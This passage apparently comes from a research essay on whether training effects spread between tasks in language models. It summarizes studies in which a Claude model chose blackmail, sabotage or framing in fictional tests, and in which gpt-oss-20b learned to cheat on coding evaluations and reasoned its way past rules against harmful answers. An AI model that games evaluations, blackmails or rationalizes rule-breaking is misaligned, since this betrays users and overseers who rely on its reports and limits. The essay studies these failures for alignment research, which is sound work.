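| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models got worse at medicine, but the bad training did much less damage in other areas to the model first trained on good conduct. How separate two tasks are may therefore depend on what the network learned earlier. The comparison can't show that training on good conduct was responsible, because any long period of reinforcement learning might have the same effect.

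The content of training on good behavior matters too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could achieve a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test.

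Good behavior learned in one setting can also fail to carry over to another. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models misbehaved when given software tools largely because Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted mostly of chats. They don't claim that teaching principles would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, a constitution with five rules, including never to game an evaluation, and then rewarded it for breaking them. It still learned to cheat on coding tasks, but on written tasks unlike those in training it cheated about half as often as a model given the same rewards without the constitution. For about a quarter of the training, they mixed in questions on which the model was rewarded for following the constitution. This did not reduce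 cheating on code, so the model could learn the rule in conversation without applying it to programming.

Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models that knew the constitution first reasoned that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the model without the constitution. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference, which seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' results. But Khursheed and colleagues trained only one small model, once per constitution, and a better reason might have worked better than their main one for avoiding harm, which was that doing so served American interests.

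### How to tell interference from a shared value

The argument against modularity is that developers can't learn or correct one reward function independently of the others. With 20 tasks, changing the reward function for any one could affect the other 19, which makes 380 possible side effects to check. For example, correcting the network's behavior on one task might undo something it learned that another task needs.

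The hopeful interpretation of this spread is that the network learns something the tasks have in common, like the person's own reward in repeated inverse reinforcement learning. If training on health conversations also makes a model honest when it writes code, that would suggest the network stores honesty once, as a library should, and developers don't need a separate honesty reward for every task. But the persona studies suggest that what the tasks share may come from pretraining text. An assistant might learn a general idea of courtesy from the internet and miss what the resident finds courteous.

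A good starting point would be to train a separate copy of the network on each task and measure how its behaviour changes on the others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) provides some of the tools. It separates eight kinds of misbehaviour, compares each harmful set of training data with a harmless one, and checks whether the model has also become less capable, less coherent or more likely to refuse.

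Let $T_{ij}$ be the change on task $j$ after training on task $i$. If the tasks are separate, $T_{ij}$ is zero whenever $i$ and $j$ differ. If a single shared trait carries all the spread and the effects are small enough to be proportional, then

$$T_{ij} = a_i b_j,$$

where $a_i$ is how strongly task $i$ teaches the trait and $b_j$ is how much task $j$ depends on it. Suppose that training on health raises honesty by 12 points in coding and 6 in law, and training on business raises it by 8 points in coding. Training on business should then raise it by 4 points in law. If it lowers honesty in law instead, a single trait can't explain the results.

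Some evidence points to shared traits, but probably not to a single one. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models on many alignment tests and found an average correlation between tests of only about 0.11. The strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% that chance would usually produce.

Even a strong common factor could reflect a crude habit rather than a value. Suppose the assistant learns to save electricity in the kitchen. If it has learned a value, it should turn off the lights in an empty bedroom but leave the resident's oxygen machine running. Tests in which the right action is always to switch something off can't distinguish that value from a habit of switching things off.

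A shared value should also have the same weight in every task. The makers could offer the assistant increasing rewards for a false report and record the reward at which it first lies. If it lies about a software test for 5 points but won't lie about the resident's medicine for 20, honesty appears to count for more in care than in coding. But that conclusion holds only if the two rewards are on the same scale.
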